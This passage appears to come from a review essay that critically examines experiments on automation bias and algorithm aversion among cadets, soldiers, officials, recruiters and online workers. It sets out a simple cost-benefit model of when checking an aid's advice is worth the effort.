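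The aversion figures have a worse problem. The researchers counted a trial as aversion if the AI's advice was right and the person did not switch to it. The counts show that they included trials in which the person's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to switch to. Cadets had 229 instances of "aversion" in about 258 trials with right advice. Even by guessing, they would have started with the right answer in about half of those trials, so at most about 129 could have been real rejections. If their first answers were as accurate as during practice, the limit is about 60.

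This way of counting limits aversion to the share of trials with right advice, about 50 per cent, and everyone who answered correctly and kept their answer raises the figure towards that limit. The two groups would have had similar figures almost regardless of what they thought of the AI. The data therefore do not support the researchers' conclusions that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups and that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice. The researchers warn that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. To measure aversion, they would have to count only the trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

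### Did training protect the cadets?

*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, an article on the news site Defense One, presented the study as evidence about training. West Point had made humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. Horowitz told the site that the results suggest training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today.

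Nobody assigned the cadets to training at random, and there was no group of untrained cadets. West Point also selects its students. Even without training, the cadets may have been better at the task, or have taken an aircraft-identification test more seriously than people filling in an online survey.

The difference in skill is the easiest of these explanations to examine, because the regression adjusts for practice scores, along with age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. In one version of the regression, cadets were still 10.5 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice, with a range of uncertainty from about 3 to 18 points, so practice scores don't account for the gap. But the practice had only five rounds, and someone who guesses every time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right. The scores are therefore a crude measure of skill, and adjusting for them probably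 removes only part of the true difference.

The same regression gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. If it had, people with a stronger AI background should have followed wrong advice less often than others in their own group, but the researchers found no detectable relationship. They tested only for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Still, the cadets seem to have differed because of something that the AI background score did not capture.

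The public answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, which further complicates the comparison. The researchers argue that this matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on technology, the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. The first argument is fair for the task itself. But the researchers assume that training is the most important difference, which the comparison would need to show, and they accept elsewhere that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from the spread of AI tools since 2022. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for nationality.

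One result does fit the idea that cadets judged advice differently. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no detectable difference. The young public did not respond to either the testing or the type of adviser. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help anyone answer correctly here because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

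Training remains a plausible explanation, and an academy could easily test it by randomly assigning cadets to take the AI course before or after the experiment.

### Whether to approve a strike

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

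The team's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that soldiers approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from the AI, but that this difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

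They measured whether approval depended on the source of a recommendation, not whether people followed wrong advice. Suppose soldiers approve 70 per cent of strikes when a human recommends them and 55 per cent when an AI does. The researchers would call this aversion. But if the soldiers can't tell the AI's mistakes from its sound recommendations, they will also approve 55 per cent of its mistakes. Finding that soldiers trust an AI less than they trust people therefore doesn't show that they will catch most of its errors.

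A lower approval rate is also not necessarily a failing. It is algorithm aversion only if following the AI would have given better results, which depends on how accurate the AI would be compared with a human officer. Demanding stronger evidence makes sense when more civilians may die. Demanding more from an AI than from a person makes sense only if the AI is less reliable or harder to question, which approval rates don't measure.

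The same applies to the effect of the extra detail. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". The gap could have disappeared because the detail helped soldiers recognise good targets, so they approved the AI's recommendations more often, which would be an improvement. It could also have disappeared because a longer message looked more convincing and soldiers approved everything more readily, which would not be an improvement.

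Reports from the war in Gaza suggest the opposite behaviour. According to a passage of the paper quoted in a comment on Schneier's post, an Israeli system called Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Many operators reportedly came to trust it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wondered whether soldiers in the study behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

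That may be part of the answer, but the work was also different. A survey respondent considering a few scenarios has time to think about each, whereas an operator with a long queue of targets has a reason to hurry and, after many approvals without visible consequences, little reason to doubt. The flight-simulator experiments with constant automation found that people monitor worst in roughly those conditions. Readers also cannot tell from the twenty-second figure alone whether the operators were right to approve, or how long they would have spent on a human analyst's suggestion. The reports and the experiment may both be accurate about what they cover.

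### A robot that disagrees at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in two experiments decided whether ambiguous images showed enemy combatants or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

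Random disagreement contains no information, so giving way to it lowers the accuracy of anyone who is right more than half the time. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time on her own and gives way to half of the robot's random objections. When the robot objects, she keeps half of her correct answers (35 per cent) and corrects half of her wrong ones (15 per cent), so she ends up right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

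Participants trusted the robot about as much on a screen as in the room. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one. These comparisons between robots can't show whether people would have resisted a human adviser who disagreed as arbitrarily as the robots did.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play a gunner who uses a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person appeared, and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

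Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and these labels could be correct or incorrect. Other clips had no labels. The researchers also varied whether the person wore civilian or military clothes, was a man or a woman, and held a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or a phone. The rules of engagement and the laws of war determined the right decision in each clip, so the researchers could score every choice as correct or incorrect.

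The labels made no detectable difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. They call for research on when soldiers do.

This experiment has an advantage over the others because the clips without labels provide an unaided baseline for the same kind of decision, but it is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The trainees made 972 decisions. If the clips were split equally between correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels, each comparison would involve about 324 decisions on each side, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of around seven percentage points. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8 per cent of the trials where they received it. An effect of that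 size could have gone undetected in the Australian experiment, so the two results are compatible.

People may also say one thing about a machine's advice and do another. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned the robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. These responses are some evidence of scepticism, but people's accounts of their own behaviour can be wrong, as with the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there.

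### Where the results conflict

The Israeli and West Point studies do not contradict each other over automation bias, because a soldier can prefer a human source and still miss an AI's errors. The cadets' rate of following wrong advice measures how often they missed an AI's mistake, while the Israeli approval rates measure whose recommendations soldiers prefer. "Aversion" also differs between the studies, since the cadets counted as averse at West Point were largely people who had been right from the start.

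Studies disagree on whether soldiers treat an AI differently from a person. An Israeli study found that they did, but one at West Point detected no difference, although both varied the source in the same way. The most likely explanation is that the stakes differed. At West Point, participants identified aircraft in pictures, where a mistake harms nobody, whereas the Israeli participants had to imagine approving a strike that would kill civilians. Within the Israeli study, the gap between human and AI was largest when the expected harm was high, which differences between the two armies can't explain. To settle this, researchers could give the same soldiers decisions with low and high stakes, include wrong recommendations in both, and label half of the recommendations as human.

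Holbrook's and Dobos's results are the hardest to reconcile. Both teams asked people to decide whether to shoot someone who might be harmless, and both gave them machine output that was sometimes wrong. Holbrook's participants deferred to it, while Dobos's Australian trainees seem to have ignored it. The trainees had practised shooting decisions and could watch a person for up to 20 seconds, whereas Holbrook deliberately made the images ambiguous.

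The studies also differed in how the machine intervened. The trainees saw a label beside an object, which is easy to overlook, and nobody asked them to reconsider. Holbrook's robot contradicted people after they had answered and let them change their answers, and that second chance may itself have suggested that they had made a mistake. If that explains the difference in results, some people would have reversed their answers even without a robot. Neither team tested this by giving some participants a second chance to answer but no advice.

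## Officials, recruiters and online workers

Officials who decide whether to renew teachers' contracts, and recruiters who sort job applications, usually have more time than gunners and more documents to check. But they may never learn whether they chose well, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done. Their work is also largely judging people, so their own prejudices can affect which of a machine's errors they notice.

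### Advice that fits a stereotype

In two experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants, people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were not detectably more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the researchers concluded that they had found no evidence of automation bias.

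This conclusion holds only if the term is defined narrowly. As in the Israeli study of soldiers, comparing the two labels doesn't show whether people resisted bad advice.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively. The researchers call this selective adherence. It occurred whether the advice came from the human expert or the algorithm.

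A likely explanation is that people check predictions that surprise them. A reviewer who already expects a minority teacher to do badly accepts a prediction of poor performance without looking further. The same prediction about a majority teacher surprises her, so she compares it with the other evidence. Suppose an algorithm makes equal numbers of errors about the two groups, wrongly predicting poor performance for ten majority teachers and ten minority teachers. If reviewers catch six of the errors about majority teachers and three of those about minority teachers, the remaining errors affect four majority teachers and seven minority teachers. A trial that reported only the overall result, nine errors caught out of 20, would not show this difference.

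When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but this time found no selective adherence either. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody had tested civil servants before the scandal, and they may always have differed from the public.

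In an experiment with 124 street-level police officers, participants tended to trust a mock algorithm's advice when it confirmed what they already thought, rather than across the board. This can be sensible, since two independent judgements that agree are more likely to be right than either alone. But the trust may be only apparent, because an officer who ignores the algorithm will still seem to follow it whenever it agrees with her.

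### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, one of the purposes of oversight under the AI Act. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

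About a third of the professionals chose applicants without AI help. Another third had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither. The instructions explained the difference and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead to discrimination. The screen also showed the marks each applicant received for gender and nationality, so the professionals could see the discrimination.

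Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether they had the generic or the fair AI. The professionals' oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, Germans and Italians had each tended to say that they preferred applicants of their own nationality.

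The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's in-house policy unit, first wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A later summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were as likely to follow an AI programmed for fairness as one that was not. The earlier wording better describes the 55 per cent rate of agreement. If the AI always prefers one applicant in a pair, someone who tosses a coin will agree with it half the time, and someone who shares a few of its preferences will agree more often without reading its advice. The professionals' choices also matched their own stated preferences as closely with an AI as without one, so many of them seem to have relied on their own judgement, including their prejudices.

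The generic AI predicted applicants' results correctly about 91 or 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for the fair AI, although the researchers did not confirm these figures on a separate group of applicants. Professionals whose pay depended on results therefore had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, and doing so was not necessarily over-reliance. An accurate aid can still discriminate, and a trial that scores only right and wrong answers will miss that harm. In follow-up sessions with 13 volunteers from the experiment, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

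### Recruiters with a better or a worse aid

A good aid can also make recruiters careless. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

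Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three aids, and told those with an aid how reliable it was. The recruiters first practiced on 12 applications with feedback. The table shows the results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Aid | Aid's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
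| Worse | about 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better | about 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the better aid spent much less time on each application than those with the worse one, but not detectably less than recruiters working alone. The worse aid made people work longer, perhaps because they knew it was wrong in a quarter of cases. The groups hardly differed in how many sections of each application they opened.

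Dell'Acqua concluded that a firm may get better decisions from a less accurate aid, but the evidence is weak. The accuracy of recruiters with the worse aid and those with the better aid differed by one percentage point, well within chance. On a second measure, which also took account of the recruiters' confidence, those with the worse aid scored 7.4 out of 10 and those with the better aid 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Dell'Acqua also concluded that the worse aid's benefit came from experienced recruiters, but its effect on accuracy did not differ significantly between experienced and less experienced recruiters.

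Another set of figures is hard to believe. Recruiters followed the worse aid in only 53 per cent of cases, according to the paper. If the recruiters and the aid were each right about 75 per cent of the time, the recruiters must have caught nearly all of the aid's errors while rejecting almost a third of its correct advice. The instructions described those errors as close calls, which should have made them the hardest to catch.

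Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the experiment. Recruiters using the better aid made about 26 errors per 100 applications, while the aid itself made about 15, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. At least 11 of their errors must therefore have come from overruling correct advice, which is algorithm aversion. Even with the aid they knew to be almost perfect, recruiters rejected the advice about 15 per cent of the time.

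Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the stated accuracy. They described the better aid as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these words might have affected how hard people worked. He doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

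In 2023, Kupfer and colleagues tested how to make people check a hiring tool's assessments, an experiment Spichak (2024) describes in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. The 93 participants saw a dashboard that showed each candidate's suitability score, education, abilities, personality and conversation with a chatbot. They had to open more detailed screens to verify the dashboard's assessment.

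Participants chose suitable candidates more often when they had information about the tool's error rates and biases. Ratings on several factors also helped more than a single overall score. Telling participants that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but the experiment had so few people that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even with only two equal groups and one choice per person, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points either way.

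### Correcting an AI for a small fee

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 workers from the online platform Prolific. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers planted errors like those real language models make.

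Half of the workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. This small amount of extra work made them mark fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the other group, but there was no detectable difference after statistical adjustment. In terms of signal detection theory, the extra work seems to have made workers less willing to mark figures as incorrect without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

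At least a week beforehand, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Beck and colleagues treat scepticism as an advantage, but their design favoured sceptics. They scored only the last seven tables, and four of those had wrong figures, so the aid was right less than half the time. If a sceptic caught an extra 10 per cent of the wrong figures compared with an enthusiast, but also rejected an extra 5 per cent of the right ones, her accuracy on these tables would be about 3.6 percentage points higher. With an aid that was right nine times out of ten, it would be 3.5 points lower.

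The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the AI caused. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Many would probably have got the tables with this last type of error wrong on their own.

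### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Newer experiments let people decide whether to ask for advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three, with 1,372 participants in total, that used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

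One group worked on puzzles alone, and another could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The second group did not know that the researchers had programmed the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). When the chatbot was wrong, participants got about 31 per cent of the puzzles right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Brian's Newsletter's *The AI Mind Trick* reports that wrong answers lowered scores by about 15 percentage points compared with the group working alone, and right answers raised them by about 25.

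People working alone therefore got roughly 46 per cent right, and those with the chatbot got about 71 per cent right when its advice was correct. Most of the 40-point gap between correct and wrong advice comes from the benefit of correct advice. The 15-point loss from wrong advice understates the effect when people asked for help, which they did in little more than half of the trials. If wrong answers did no harm in the other trials, the loss was nearly 30 points where people did ask.

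Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. A person who gets fewer than half of such puzzles right has good reason to use a chatbot she expects to be mostly right, although the term suggests a failing. The stronger evidence of a problem is that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even when its answer was wrong. The answer of 10 cents also takes only a moment to check, since if the ball cost that much, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

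Participants were more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less, or had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The link with intelligence fits the evidence from clinicians that skill is the most plausible protection. However, the experiment did not assign these traits at random, so the links may reflect something else, such as familiarity with the puzzles.

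### Do people with nothing at stake exaggerate the effect?

Online workers usually earn a fixed fee for each task, so they earn more per hour if they finish quickly, and accepting the aid's suggestion is often the fastest way to finish. A wrong answer has little consequence for them and harms nobody they will meet. Researchers who test these workers might therefore mistake unwillingness to work for trust in machines. A recruiter who could lose a client, or an official who must defend a decision, has more reason to check the suggestion.

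If this explained the whole effect, paying people to be right should remove it. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus and found no improvement, but the bonus was tiny. The most accurate tenth would receive £0.75 on top of £1.95. For a worker with an average chance of winning, that was worth about seven and a half pence, so the result is weak evidence of what a serious incentive would do. In earlier research on online workers, performance pay increased engagement in some studies and changed nothing in others.

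Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment for each correct answer with feedback. Together they improved people's performance, so motivation does matter, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced accuracy. Because pay and feedback were combined, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Feedback could help even someone who didn't care about the money, since it reveals that the chatbot makes mistakes.

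Beck's workers also appear to have been trying. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, and their accuracy depended heavily on the type of error. People who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have missed obvious and subtle errors equally often. Some workers wrote to the researchers that they found the task motivating in itself.

Professionals don't always pay attention either. In Dell'Acqua's study, 19 of the 181 recruiters failed a simple attention check, although he was paying them their normal rate and a bonus for accuracy. Bernstein's radiologists were also professionals, and indifference due to low pay can't explain why they missed cancers on X-rays labelled "normal".

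But paid professionals do not consistently follow automated advice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected a lot of good advice, and the professionals in Italy and Germany seem to have relied mainly on their own preferences. This could mean that people with a stake in the outcome resist advice more. It could equally reflect the tasks, since a recruiter has opinions about applicants before seeing any AI advice, while a person stuck on a puzzle may have no answer of their own.

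Lack of motivation probably makes the effect somewhat larger among online workers, but lack of skill may matter more. Beck's workers did not know the reporting rules, and most of the public in the aircraft experiment could hardly tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Paying them more would not have taught them. Outside experiments, people with more at stake do not always check more. A recruiter with 500 applications and a deadline may care about choosing well but have only a few seconds for each application.

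## What makes the effect larger or smaller

A recruiter with a few seconds for each application may be right to accept some recommendations unchecked, because every check takes time from something else. A simple model shows when a check is worth its cost:

(1 − reliability) × chance that a check catches the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

The left side is what one check saves on average. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error loses 100 minutes. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, a check saves 8 minutes and is worth doing. The two sides are equal when the aid is right 93.75 per cent of the time.

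| Situation | A check saves | A check costs | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right 95% of the time | 4 | 5 | No |
| Aid right 90% of the time | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| 95%, but checking takes half the effort | 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 95%, but an error does twice the damage | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| 90%, but a check catches only 40% of errors | 4 | 5 | No |

A small change in any of these quantities can make a sensible person go from checking everything to checking nothing. Two trials with similar aids and people could therefore get opposite results.

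Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a related rule for when to check alarms, which adds a lower limit on the share that are real. The rule assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If a correct response earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a check uses up 0.5, checking is the best choice only when between 25 and 75 per cent of alarms are real. Above that range it is better to obey every alarm, and below it to ignore them all.

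### Where the model fails

The model explains why people check less when an aid has a good record, and why Beck's workers marked fewer figures as incorrect when they had to type in a correction for each. It also fits the finding that people monitored better when a machine's reliability kept changing, if seeing failures led them to expect more failures.

The model accounts less well for people who check and still miss the error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call this "looking-but-not-seeing". People look at information that contradicts the aid but process it inattentively. The model treats the catch rate as fixed. If a long run of correct advice makes people take in less of what they look at, the catch rate falls as the aid improves, and requiring people to open the right screen will achieve little.

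*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that when an aid's reliability falls below about 75 per cent, people may keep depending on it even if they would do better without it. This may be because they are busy and the aid spares them some effort, or because they don't know how unreliable it is.

The opposite failure, relying too little on automation, is equally hard to reconcile with the model. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. On their own, they were right 65.3 per cent of the time. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could not look at the photographs again. Most participants would have done best to copy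 the system every time, but the group's final answers were right only 78.9 per cent of the time. Participants overruled a lot of correct advice and accepted some wrong advice.

The model is therefore better at predicting how often people will check than how well they will judge what they find. It is still useful for understanding the factors experimenters have varied, since most of these factors change one of its four quantities.

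### Reliability

Schuler combined the results of 22 studies in which people did a manual task while an imperfect aid monitored for problems. He separated following the aid blindly from following it after a check. This distinction matters because even someone who checks every recommendation will agree more often with an aid that is right more often.

People obeyed alarms without checking roughly seven percentage points more often for every ten-point rise in the share of alarms that were real, and they checked about five points less often. When the aid was silent, they relied on the silence without checking about nine points more often, and checked about nine points less often, for every ten-point rise in the share of silences that were correct. The checking figures are much less certain than the others, because only three articles measured checking after alarms and only two measured it during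 silence.

The type of error also seems to matter. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes, people's blind obedience to alarms dropped by about a quarter when the share of alarms that were real fell from 90 to 70 per cent. Their blind reliance on silence dropped by the same amount when the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. Perhaps people are more afraid of missing a problem than of responding to a false alarm. Other studies have found no such difference.

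In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid must be about 70 per cent reliable to be worth having. Below that, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. This figure is an average over many tasks, and the threshold for each task depends on how well people do alone and how readily they follow advice. It was 62.5 per cent in the invented trial used earlier to compare measures, but would be much higher for an expert who is nearly always right.

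A reliable aid can still lower accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), people had to spot conflicts between aircraft in an air-traffic task, with aids of varying reliability or with none. People with an aid did better than those working manually when the aid was correct, and made more errors when it was incorrect. Because the comparison is with people who had no aid, this is good evidence that the wrong advice itself lowered accuracy.

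There is strong evidence that people follow an aid more when it is more reliable. Higher reliability therefore tends to make people do worse on the cases where the aid is wrong, while making those cases rarer. The difference is large enough to change a trial's result. A trial that plants errors in half of the cases and gives feedback after each one may find no automation bias, because participants soon learn to distrust the aid. The same people might miss most of the aid's errors if it failed once in 50 cases.

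### Ease of checking, and explanations

People can only correct an aid if they have something to check it against. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where people responded to alarms of varying reliability. Without any way to check the alarms, most people either followed or ignored at least 90 per cent of them. When people could look up the information behind an alarm, far fewer did this, except with the least reliable alarms. Schuler cautions that the drop may look bigger than it was, because the researchers classified each person's behaviour over the whole session. Someone who obeyed every alarm at first and later ignored them all would count as having a mixed strategy.

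Checking is easier when the evidence is easy to find and easy to understand. Skitka's students could understand a red gauge at once, but they had to look away from the joystick task to see it. Beck's workers had the company's table in front of them and still missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Making the evidence easier to find would help Skitka's students much more than Beck's workers.

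Explaining an AI's advice often only makes the advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The reasons given for an answer don't necessarily reveal a mistake in it, and someone who can't judge those reasons may take their presence as a sign of competence.

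In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested when explanations help. In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. The team varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake, and all three affected over-reliance. The researchers suggest that explanations failed in some earlier studies because they did not make checking the AI much easier.

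This fits the model well. A line drawn through a difficult maze saves a lot of checking, because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. A paragraph on why a patient probably has pneumonia saves much less, since the doctor still has to examine the X-ray. A box around a suspicious area may save her some searching, but it can't help her find a tumour the software hasn't marked.

Of all the features of a task, ease of checking is probably the most likely to turn a positive result into a null one. The best evidence comes from the maze experiments, which directly varied how much effort checking took. Ease of checking may also help explain why the Australian cadets seemed to ignore labels while Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot. Explanations can make the effect larger or smaller, depending on whether they help people find the error.

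### Deciding first

Someone who commits to an answer before seeing the advice has already examined the evidence. She can then tell, with no extra work, which cases deserve a second look, because they are the ones where she and the aid disagree.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with three designs meant to make people think for themselves, using 199 online participants. One design asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made people wait for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with the explanations. Because this main comparison combined the designs, it doesn't show how much deciding first achieved by itself. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited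 more than others.

Later experiments varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support lowered their accuracy particularly when it came first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who agreed with the AI less often if they had first recorded a provisional answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. Recording the answer did not make them slower.

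Deciding before seeing the aid's advice may therefore make people reject more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose that, when they disagree with the aid, people who decide first accept 60 per cent of right advice instead of 70, and 25 per cent of wrong advice instead of 40. If the aid is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, they miss eight more corrections and avoid three errors, so they do worse overall. If it is right in only 50, they miss five more corrections and avoid seven or eight errors, so they do better. A hospital with an excellent aid could therefore reduce automation bias by having staff decide first, but get more diagnoses wrong.

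Deciding before seeing the system's answer does not fully protect people from its errors. Hua's participants did this, and their accuracy still fell when the system was wrong, perhaps because they could no longer see the faces.

There is fairly good evidence that deciding before seeing an aid's advice reduces the harm when that advice is wrong, though the studies are few and some are small. Deciding first could well turn a modest positive result into a null one. Most of the trials that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure. If committing to an answer makes people more resistant to wrong advice, these trials underestimate automation bias in workplaces where the aid's output appears immediately.

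### Accountability

Errors have worse consequences for people who have to answer for their decisions. In the model, doubling the loss from an error makes it worth checking an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that, as predicted, students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues also varied accountability in the experiment with professional pilots described earlier, but found no significant effect on performance. Professionals may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

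*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test of 52 students on a simulated combat-identification task. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. If the researchers divided the students equally, each of the four groups had only 13 people, so the result is fragile. The error totals also don't show how many errors came from following the aid.

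There is little other evidence on accountability. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published studies of it in people working with automation. Wilkins pointed out that in earlier research the experimenter was usually in the room, so participants may have responded to an authority figure as much as to the prospect of explaining themselves. In his own experiment, 40 participants played a computer game that did not measure automation bias, and half expected an interview afterward. Those expecting an interview shared resources differently from the others but did not report feeling significantly more prepared to justify their decisions.

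The effect also depends on what people are held accountable for. Accountability for missed disease can lead to commission errors, as the legal worries of two of Kim's radiologists suggest, and accountability for the number of scans read per hour would presumably discourage checking altogether. Reminding people that the final decision is theirs may not be enough, since it made no detectable difference in Kupfer's hiring experiment.

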